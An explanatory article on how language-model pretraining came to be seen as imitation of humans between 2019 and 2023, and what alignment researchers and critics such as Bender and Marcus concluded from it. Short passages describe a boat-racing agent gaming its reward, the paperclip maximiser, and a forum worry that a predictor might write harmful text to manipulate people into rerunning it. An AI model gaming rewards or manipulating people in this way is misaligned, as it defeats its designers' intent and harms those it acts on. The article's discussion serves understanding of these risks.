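# Language model pretraining as imitation of humans: how the idea arose and what it meant for AI safety, 2019 to 2023

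## What is a language model trained to do, and why call it imitation?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. To generate text, a second program uses those probabilities to pick the next piece, over and over. The best-known language models are the GPT models of the American company OpenAI, on which the chatbot ChatGPT runs. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, and between 2019 and 2023 many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, came to describe them as systems that learn to imitate humans. Some of these researchers found this reassuring, because they thought an imitator of people might stay near human ability, pick up human values and have no goals of its own. Others replied that the description made the models sound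 safer than they were, and critics from linguistics and AI ethics doubted that the models captured anything beyond the surface of writing. Much of this disagreement depends on how the training works.

### From web pages to a chatbot

Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the tokens so far and returns, for each token on the list, the probability that it comes next.

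Pretraining gives those parameters useful values. The model receives a passage from a large collection of text and, at every position, produces probabilities for the next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token the author actually wrote, and repeats this with other passages. Nobody has to label the text, because each passage already contains the correct next tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which was trained this way on 300 billion tokens.

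A few engineers still choose the human writing that a language model is trained to imitate. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered 8 million web pages, taking only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). For GPT-3, 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the rest from a smaller set of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Brown's team drew more often on sources that it rated highly, so GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

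Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call this sampling. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning describes the two usual ways to pick a token. The program can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them. If a model gives two continuations 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. The prose that a reader sees therefore depends on this setting as well as on the training.

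A base model adapts to whatever text comes first, which is why OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like". This also makes base models awkward to use, because they may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Brown and colleagues found a version of this problem on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so the model assigns some probability to other sensible continuations. When the researchers placed several completed examples before the passage, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% to 86%, with no change to its parameters.

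Companies that want a dependable assistant train the base model further, and all training after pretraining is called post-training. Instruction tuning continues the training on examples of requests followed by good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's responses. Developers then train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the first model towards responses that the second one scores highly.

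Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied both methods to GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the instruction tuning and 33,000 for the rankings. Human raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the gap to the goal of pretraining, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

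### What the loss measures

Training needs a single number for how far off the model was, and that number is the loss. For each token that the author actually wrote, take the probability that the model gave it and compute the negative of its natural logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The unit is the nat. The pretraining loss is the average of these costs over the text:

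$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $q$ is the probability that the model gave. Now let $p$ stand for the true proportions, that is, how often writers go on with each token after the same beginning. On average over text that people write, the cost splits into two parts, because $-\log q$ equals $-\log p$ plus $\log(p/q)$:

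$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q] = \mathbb{E}_p[-\log p] + \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The left side is the cross-entropy. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable people's writing remains even to someone who knows the true probabilities. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree everywhere. Training can reduce only the KL term, because the entropy is a property of the text. If training goes well, the loss falls towards the entropy, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains.

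Suppose that people who write "She poured the milk into the" continue with "glass" 90% of the time and "bowl" 10% of the time. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.362 nats. Of that loss, 0.325 nats is unavoidable because it is the entropy of a 90/10 split, and the remaining 0.037 is the model's error.

| Model's probabilities (glass / bowl) | Loss in nats | Unavoidable | Model's error |
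|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.037 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.409 | 0.325 | 0.084 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The 98/2 model has a higher loss than the 80/20 model, even though it is more confident in the most common continuation. The model that reproduces the writers' proportions has the lowest loss. If one writer in ten gets a date wrong in some context, the best prediction there gives the wrong date a probability of 10%. In this respect the loss measures how closely a model matches the writers, and accuracy about the world counts only so far as the writers were accurate. Alignment researchers came to disagree about how much skill a model would need to get all the proportions right.

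The unavoidable loss, or floor, is the loss of the best possible predictor that sees only this much text. On average, more context never raises the entropy, and it can lower it. If the previous page had described a box of cereal, the split might be 2/98 in favour of "bowl", and the floor would fall from 0.325 to 0.098.

Nobody knows $p$ for real text, since most sentences occur once, so researchers have to estimate the floor from how the loss falls as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits a constant for the floor in each kind of data and finds that the rest of the loss shrinks along a smooth curve, a power law, as the computing power spent on training increases. The fitted constant equals the entropy only under assumptions about unlimited data and computing power. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative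 Models*, also identify the entropy as the limit and add that it is hard to estimate in advance.

They also warn against using the loss curve to predict particular skills. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill accounts for only a small part of it. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, while the loss fell smoothly throughout.

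### The authors as demonstrators

Engineers called this kind of training imitation learning long before GPT. The system learns a task by reproducing what a demonstrator did, without any score for how well it is doing. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record what an expert did in each situation and train the system to predict those actions. Self-driving research used behaviour cloning as early as 1988.

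Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain how pretraining corresponds to behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action creates a new situation by adding that token to the end of the text. The demonstrator is whatever process produced the training text. With these substitutions, behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss and next-token pretraining have the same formula. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already applied the term "imitation learning" to training with the ordinary language-modelling loss on examples of good behaviour. Instruction tuning fits the description as well as pretraining does, with hired contractors as the demonstrators instead of the people who wrote the web text.

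Pretraining matches behavioral cloning formally, but its demonstrators are more mixed. Someone who clones a driver picks a good one, whereas pretraining text comes from physicists and cranks alike. The mathematics doesn't require a good demonstrator; Foster and colleagues allow an arbitrary one. To reach a low loss on this mixture, a model must use the text so far as a clue to who is writing. OpenAI saw an advantage in the variety, because a diverse collection of web pages contains "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks", such as translation and summarization. The writers also knew things that they left out of the text; a reporter, for example, works from notes and telephone calls, but a model that continues the headline has only the headline.

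When a model trained to copy a human driver drifts a little, it reaches a position the human was never in. The recordings don't show how to recover from there, so the drift grows. A language model continues its own output, so small errors could accumulate over a long text in the same way, and a small error per token does not guarantee a faithful copy over many pages. Foster and colleagues consider tasks with a bounded score for the whole response, such as one point for a correct answer. They prove that the gap between model and demonstrator then does not depend directly on length, but on how well the model learned the distribution of whole texts. Their proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Without that assumption, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) constructs cases in which next-token prediction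 learns nothing useful although a good model exists.

### What "imitation" can mean

The sentence "language models imitate people" can be a claim about the training task, the output or the inner workings of the model. People often switch between these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

As a claim about training, calling pretraining imitation means that the model learns to predict text that people wrote, with those people as the demonstrators. This is true of a base model by construction, except for any machine-made text in its training data.

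The same training task can produce good or bad copies, so a claim that a model's output resembles human writing has to be tested on the output. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They took 25 headlines from a news website, had four of the models write short articles to match, and showed groups of about 80 Americans a mixture of these and the originals. They later repeated the quiz with the other four models. Readers told the smallest model's articles from human ones with 76% accuracy, but managed only 52% for the largest model, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy for the largest model was also 52% in a second test with articles of around 500 words. This is strong evidence of resemblance in one genre, as judged by members of the public who did not check facts. The researchers noted that factual errors, repetition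 and odd phrasing could still give the articles away, though readers often missed them.

The third claim, that the computation inside the model resembles human thought, does not follow from either of the others. To predict the rest of a page that begins a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some procedure that produces the right digits, and a pupil's long multiplication is only one such procedure. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out in their post *The Persona Selection Model* that the networks are built very differently from brains and that their training is quite unlike human learning. They also report that AI assistants nevertheless generalise from examples in strikingly human ways. They explain this through the human-like characters that a model learns to write, though they are unsure how complete the explanation is.

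### Why an imitator looked safer

Interest in imitation came from a worry about a different kind of AI, one trained to maximise a score. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to race well, but they rewarded it for points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

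This mismatch is funny in a game, but alignment researchers feared it in a system able to plan in the real world, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. The standard example is a machine built to make paperclips that uses everything within reach, including its makers, for that purpose. A more capable optimiser would make the problem worse, since it would find more of the routes that the designers had failed to rule out. Foster and colleagues motivate imitation learning in robotics with an everyday version of this difficulty, that it is often simple to demonstrate a behaviour but hard to write a reward that produces it.

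Before the first GPT model appeared in 2018, alignment researchers, notably Paul Christiano, had proposed building AI that imitates people as a safer approach. A system that does what a thoughtful person would do in its place has no score to maximize, and its mistakes should resemble a person's. GPT-2 and GPT-3 seemed to come close to such an imitator, though no one had built them for that purpose.

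### The models that matter

- **GPT-2, 14 February 2019.** A base model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse and released it on 5 November 2019, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported.
- **GPT-3, May 2020.** A base model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.
- **InstructGPT, March 2022.** GPT-3 after instruction tuning and RLHF.
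- **ChatGPT, 30 November 2022.** A public chatbot on a successor to GPT-3, with post-training similar to InstructGPT's.
- **GPT-4, 14 March 2023.** A more capable successor, with post-training from the start of its public life. OpenAI did not publish its size or its training data.

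## How did alignment researchers read GPT-2 and GPT-3?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published sample texts but withheld the model that wrote them. Alignment researchers, and bloggers who followed their work, read the samples closely and disagreed about how much the model understood. Several noticed that the quality of its writing depended on whose writing it seemed to be continuing. From 2020 they could test this on GPT-3, a much stronger model.

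### What GPT-2 could write

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, and the model could sometimes continue an opening coherently for more than a page. On subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, OpenAI estimated that about half of the samples were reasonable. On technical or obscure subjects the results could be poor. The model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, or described fires burning under water. OpenAI's researchers picked the published samples by hand, but thought they were fairly typical.

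GPT-2 set records on several tests without being trained for them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. OpenAI's researchers expected such scores to rise with more data and computing power, because they saw each task as part of predicting text in general.

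OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a 117-million-parameter version less than a tenth of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and then the full model. Solaiman (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly more than the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019) cited this small difference as a reason to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse outside such studies.

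### Good style and bad sense

Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, reported that OpenAI's samples all looked normal when she skimmed them, like a real press release or fantasy novel, but that she noticed contradictions and errors when she concentrated. A mock science report gave its unicorns a single distinctive horn and, a sentence later, four horns. In a battle scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Another sample put the volume of a human brain at one and a half cubic centimetres, when the real figure is over a thousand.

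Constantin concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. She also thought much human talk needs no more reasoning than GPT-2's. The economist Robin Hanson had complained that his typical student learned which words go together without learning how the concepts fit, and Constantin found this plausible. Her evidence came from reading GPT-2's samples herself and showing them to a few acquaintances, some of whom found nothing wrong even when asked to look. Brown and colleagues later got a similar result with larger groups in their quiz on GPT-3's news articles.

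In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, compared the same errors to dreams. He drew on a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns concepts because they improve its predictions. The concept "bird", for example, helps it predict whether a chirping noise will continue. He thought GPT-2 had learned about the world the same way. Given a sentence about Legolas and Gimli, it brought in Aragorn, Gandalf and a ring, and ended the battle with speeches about bravery. On this theory, the sleeping brain keeps predicting with no senses to correct it, much as GPT-2 continues a text without checking it against anything. Alexander admitted that he did not fully follow the neuroscience, and he also suggested more simply that keeping characters and settings consistent may be the hardest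 part of prediction, so any weak predictor fails there first. Both explanations concern the model's inner workings, and a few samples are not enough to establish what those are.

GPT-2 was also relevant to an old dispute in psychology. In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists built small neural networks to model single rules of grammar, such as the English past tense, and the networks made mistakes that children don't make. GPT-2 handled agreement, irregular verbs and nested clauses, nearly always correctly. Some readers therefore thought linguists should study it as evidence of what a learner can pick up from text, even if it wrote nonsense. GPT-2 had mixed results with invented words, a classic test for children, so it may well learn good grammar differently from a child.

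### A crowd of imitated researchers

*Implications of GPT-2* (2019), a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, drew the much bolder conclusion that a model could take a person's place if a judge could not tell the two apart. Gurkenglas, the user who posted it, imagined the judge typing one half of a Turing test while the model generated the other. The web contains transcripts of such tests and stories about them, so a good enough predictor should continue a transcript as a person would.

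Alignment researchers already had a use in mind for such a stand-in. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Nobody can copy a person, but a program can run a model as many times as needed, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. Gurkenglas proposed having the model imitate an AI safety researcher at every point in HCH and using this setup to work on the alignment problem.

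The post also described GPT-2 as a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers". A utility maximiser predicts how much each possible action would add to some score and takes the one that adds most. Training a language model involves no such choice, because nothing in the process compares ways of influencing the world. If HCH could solve problems that a single researcher cannot, it would do so using parts that only imitate people.

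One commenter doubted that GPT-2 could even sort the list 3, 1, 2, 2, and expected it to get the median of five small numbers wrong at least one time in five. Someone replied that the small public version produced sorted lists more often than not. The sceptic reasonably answered that "2,3" is probably more common on the web than "3,2", so a sorted list might not show any ability to sort. After GPT-3 came out, another commenter pointed to its arithmetic and argued with the sceptic about whether a sum with different numbers is a new problem. These arguments did not address the weakest step in the proposal, from passing as human to doing research. Constantin's experience suggests that a judge can accept text that makes no sense, and in research a hidden error can ruin the result.

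A different commenter worried that a network trained to predict text might aim for a perfect prediction score. Such a network might write something harmful that leads people to run it many more times, on inputs where a perfect score is certain. A defender of the post replied that the score exists only during training, and that a predictor has no preference about whether anyone runs it again. The commenter then accepted that the danger was better described as a problem of inner optimisers, alignment researchers' term for networks that come out of training with aims of their own. The defender had set that problem aside from the start. Nobody in the thread had a way to check whether training a model to predict text could produce an inner optimiser, so the question remained open.

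### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

GPT-2 had shown some ability to translate and answer questions, but specialised systems did far better. Brown's team tested three ways of giving GPT-3 a task without changing its parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as to translate English into French, and the word to translate. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example. A few-shot prompt adds more, typically 10 to 100, within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The most likely continuation of a page of solved translations is another translation.

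On TriviaQA, a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it matched or beat every system that had been trained specifically for the test and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. Examples often helped larger models more than smaller ones. GPT-3 was still weak on some tests, including ANLI, which involves judging whether one statement follows from another.

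Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or only help it recognise one it had already seen in training. If the examples mostly help with recognition, a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability that the model has.

### Why predicting text might require understanding

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the best-known case that next-token prediction would lead to general ability. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) he argued that simple neural networks grow more intelligent as their size, data and computing power increase, because intelligent behaviour eventually becomes the easiest remaining way to lower the loss. He described the stages of training by their loss in bits per character.

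| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it guesses at random among 256 possible characters |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and some punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences in a row sound human |
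| About 0.7 | Branwen's figure for a person who does the same task |

Early gains in prediction are large and come from crude patterns, while later gains are tiny, even when they fix mistakes that are obvious to a reader. For example, a sentence might say that Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on average at that word, or only 0.014 bits per character over a sentence of about 70 characters. A story in which a dead character speaks again ten sentences later adds even less to the average loss. Branwen concluded that most of what people call intelligence lies in the last fraction of a bit, where a model has to follow arguments, causes and other people's schemes to predict better.

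Branwen expected that a model could get by on memorising sums only at first, while the sums are few and a table of them takes up little room. A web-sized collection of text contains so many sums that the table becomes enormous, and a general procedure for addition takes less room and predicts better. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, summarised the essay in the Alignment Newsletter and gave an example. To predict the last word of a sentence about a man who has six eggs and finds fourteen more, a model needs to add.

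Branwen had long found this argument clever and unconvincing. A model with a low enough loss would have to understand a great deal, but nothing guaranteed that training would reach such a loss. It might take more text than exists, or progress might stall at surface patterns. GPT-3 changed his mind. He had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but at 175 billion the loss was still falling along the same curve as for much smaller models. Still, he knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at GPT-3's size, or who could say what a further drop in the loss would bring.

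Shah called the scaling hypothesis easily the most important hypothesis for forecasting AI. The main effect he saw on safety researchers was that they expected powerful AI sooner, and he knew of only three or four who had changed what they worked on. He thought the hypothesis should also change how researchers reason about a model's goals, because the training text shapes a model far more than the training objective does. For example, a new model trained to predict a very large amount of text written by a well-behaved model would probably behave well too, even though its training objective was the same as GPT-3's.

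Developers could also have trained a model on the same web text with another objective, such as filling in blanked-out words, and Shah expected the result to be much the same. He therefore doubted that a future GPT would be "trying" to predict the next word in the sense of planning ways to do it, such as persuading people to become more predictable. This answered the commenter who, two years earlier, had feared a network that would pursue a perfect score. Another researcher objected that some objectives might make a well-behaved model far more likely than other objectives would. Shah agreed that his argument did not rule this out, and he had already called the claim that the objective hardly matters its weakest step.

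### The prompt as a choice of author

The prompt for one of OpenAI's samples was a homework assignment to describe the reasons for the American Civil War. GPT-2 produced a rambling essay that contradicted itself and credited Thomas Jefferson with a line by John Adams. Constantin thought it read like the work of a real C-student. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, one reader suggested that the model was responding to the word "homework". Another, who worked in the field, said that an opening such as "The causes of the civil war are as follows" would not have produced the style of a school essay.

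The essay may be bad because GPT-2 had learned little about the war, or because it was good at imitating schoolchildren, mistakes included. A defender of *Implications of GPT-2* had argued more generally that a model predicts a speaker better if it can infer how intelligent the speaker is, so it should produce intelligent text when the preceding text implies an intelligent speaker. If so, a model writes about as well as the author implied by the prompt, up to the limit of its ability, and a poor answer need not show poor ability.

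Choosing a prompt thus became a way to choose which author the model would imitate. Commenters in the same thread had an early disagreement about how to do this. Gurkenglas wanted to open with a statement that what followed was the transcript of a passed Turing test. Another commenter preferred to introduce the text as a conversation between two people, arguing that a model meant to sound human should draw on human conversation rather than on the output of older chat programs. A third thought it would be good to develop a theory of which prompts are useful and safe.

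Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell took up that work with GPT-3 in their 2021 paper on prompt programming. They treated writing a prompt as choosing an author and a situation. To get a good translation, for example, they wrote a line in which a masterful French translator is about to translate the phrase. They found that zero-shot prompts could do better than few-shot ones, and concluded that examples often point the model to a task it has already learned. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognises one it learned in training. This result favours recognition, at least for the tasks that Reynolds and McDonell tried. Janus's essay "Simulators" later built a general account of GPT on the same observation.

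The idea that a language model writes as a character can be used to excuse any failure. When GPT-3 could not learn to recognise balanced parentheses in a text-adventure game, alignment researchers argued over whether the model lacked the ability or was writing a character who lacked it. The samples could not settle the matter, but the model's probabilities offer a partial test. Researchers can give the model the same problem in two prompts, one with a brilliant mathematician answering and one with a fool, and compare the probabilities of the right answer. If the probability is much higher with the mathematician, the model had the ability. If it is low in both cases, the model probably cannot solve the problem, although a better prompt might still show that it can.

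### Marcus's tests

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had studied how children learn the past tense, drew the opposite lesson from the failures. He held that networks like GPT-2 learn which words go together but not how the parts of a sentence combine into a meaning, and that more data would not fix this. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he granted that the model worked remarkably well in many ways and that its sentences often looked human, but he called it "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". Alexander quoted this line in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022).

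Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then tested GPT-3 by writing short passages that call for common sense and letting the model continue them. In one, a thirsty person with a blocked nose has absent-mindedly added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reported all 157 tests, which covered about 80 distinct examples, nearly all of them at two different settings. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Since they wrote the passages to probe for weakness, the 45% success rate is a poor guide to how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use, though it does show that failures were easy to find.

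Defenders of GPT-3 replied that many of the passages read like the opening of a story. A reader of fiction who learns that a character with a blocked nose has carelessly mixed a drink and sniffed it may well expect a poisoning. On this view, GPT-3 had recognised the genre, and Marcus and Davis had marked it down on a question their prompts never asked. The reply has some force against single examples but less against a failure rate this high, because Marcus and Davis were testing knowledge of ordinary facts, and a writer who knows that grape juice is harmless would seldom have it kill a character.

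Davis (2022) also questioned what a clever prompt can prove. GPT-3 tended to give straight answers to nonsense questions, but the LessWrong user rictic reported that it could often tell nonsense from sensible questions if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis suspected that the model was separating common questions from uncommon ones, and that it would also reply "yo be real" to a sensible question that few people ask. A fair test of such a prompt therefore has to include unusual but sensible questions.

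Alexander retried Marcus's prompts, including six from the GPT-3 article, on later models and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) that most of the listed flaws had soon disappeared. Marcus conceded that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander was right about the particular failures, but his result is weaker evidence about size than the title *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* implies, because some of the later models were InstructGPT models, which differ from GPT-3 in their post-training. Where post-training alone turned a wrong continuation into a right answer, the base model probably already had the knowledge and was continuing the text in some other way, as the people who experimented with prompts had said.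 A list of failures also becomes less informative once it is public, since later models may train on the list and on discussion of it.

Marcus was also interested in whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, and a corrected answer does little to settle that. Meanwhile, linguists raised the more basic objection that a system trained only on text has no access to what the words mean.

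## Do language models imitate people, or only the surface of their writing?

Most AI researchers encountered the linguists' objection through *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They accepted that models such as GPT-2 learn a great deal about how people write, but argued that a system trained only to predict text could not learn what any of it means.

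### What text leaves out

Bender and Koller separate form from meaning. Form is whatever can be observed of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between an expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker uses the expression to get across. They write it as a set of pairs:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ contains the expressions of a language and $I$ contains communicative intents. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window opened, in a place they share with the listener.

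A listener usually starts from the conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whoever is speaking, and guesses the rest from the situation. Someone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China.

Bender and Koller argue that no amount of pretraining text can teach a model the relation between expressions and intents, because the text contains only the expressions. They add that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. In another study, babies learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a network that learns differently and from far more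 language than any child hears.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

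At first A notices nothing. She and B mostly exchanged small talk, and replies to small talk only need to be friendly and coherent.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never come across a rope or a coconut. But it may have noticed that the words "rope" and "coconut" appear in the same kinds of message as "mango" and "nail", to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because she assumes that whoever writes English sentences means something by them.

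Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about, so it would fail the test if she lived long enough to notice. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story contains two easily confused claims. The first is that O does not know what "coconut" refers to, since it could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. That could remain true even if O's messages were always excellent. The second is that O's messages will eventually expose it, which is a prediction about performance, and the story supports it less well. O is helpless partly because A and B had only chatted about island life, whereas the web text used to train a model includes discussion of bears, sticks and spears.

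Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter. People keep having new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Branwen began from much the same fact but concluded that training would favour a general procedure. Much of the dispute between the critics and the alignment researchers is about which of these conclusions is right.

A second thought experiment shows how hard it is to keep meaning out of text. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. The model is then asked to give the output of a program. They admit that the test is absurdly unfair, but say that this is the point, because the training data lacks what the task requires. Colleagues pointed out that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the expected output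 of a piece of code for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get at the meaning of Java this way if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests.

This concession matters more than they allowed, because web text is full of such pairings, such as forum posts that quote a program next to the error it caused. A model that uses these pairings predicts text better, even if no one designed it to use them.

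Their argument also applies only to systems trained purely on prediction. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that records more than form, such as conversations labeled as successful or unsuccessful. The rankings used in RLHF are arguably such data, because they record which responses satisfied a person. The octopus thought experiment therefore fits GPT-3 better than ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF.

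### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) took the argument from linguistics into AI ethics. It described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to the probabilities with which the forms combine and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" refers to those probabilities.

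"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that a language model's text has no basis in an intention to communicate, "any model of the world", or a model of the reader's state of mind. It held that readers supply the coherence, because they automatically form an idea of who wrote a text and what that person believes, even when nobody wrote it.

Most of the paper concerns harm. Bender and colleagues first argue that a huge collection of web text does not represent humanity. A 2016 survey of Reddit, whose links were used to collect GPT-2's training text, found that 67% of its American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can narrow the range of writers further. The developers of one large web collection discarded every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex, and so probably removed many pages written by and for gay people. A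 model trained on such text picks up its stereotypes, repeats them to readers, and may pass them on to later models trained on its output.

Bender and colleagues' environmental argument relies on an estimate that training one translation-style model, together with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The estimate is a poor guide to an ordinary training run because it includes the search. A single training run of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, used about as much energy as one flight across America. Their point about fairness doesn't depend on the exact figure. They ask why people in the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, should suffer the environmental harm from English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language.

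Bender and colleagues also warned that people tend to trust fluent text even when they have no good reason to. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. A clumsy translation might have made someone suspicious, but a fluent one gives no hint of an error. Bender and colleagues expected the same problem with longer texts, and they feared that extremists could fill message boards with posts from invented supporters. No person is accountable for whether such text is true. They urged developers to budget for documenting their data and to collect only as much as they could document.

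### Two readings of the same training

Alignment researchers and Bender's group agreed that a language model reproduces patterns in human writing, including its errors and prejudices, but they disagreed about what reproducing those patterns well requires.

| | Alignment researchers who saw GPT as an imitator | Bender and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What good prediction requires | Some model of the authors and of the world they write about | Statistics about how forms combine |
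| Why the output makes sense | Largely because of what the model has learned | Because readers supply the sense |
| A machine that passes for human | A possible building block for safe AI | A source of extreme harms |
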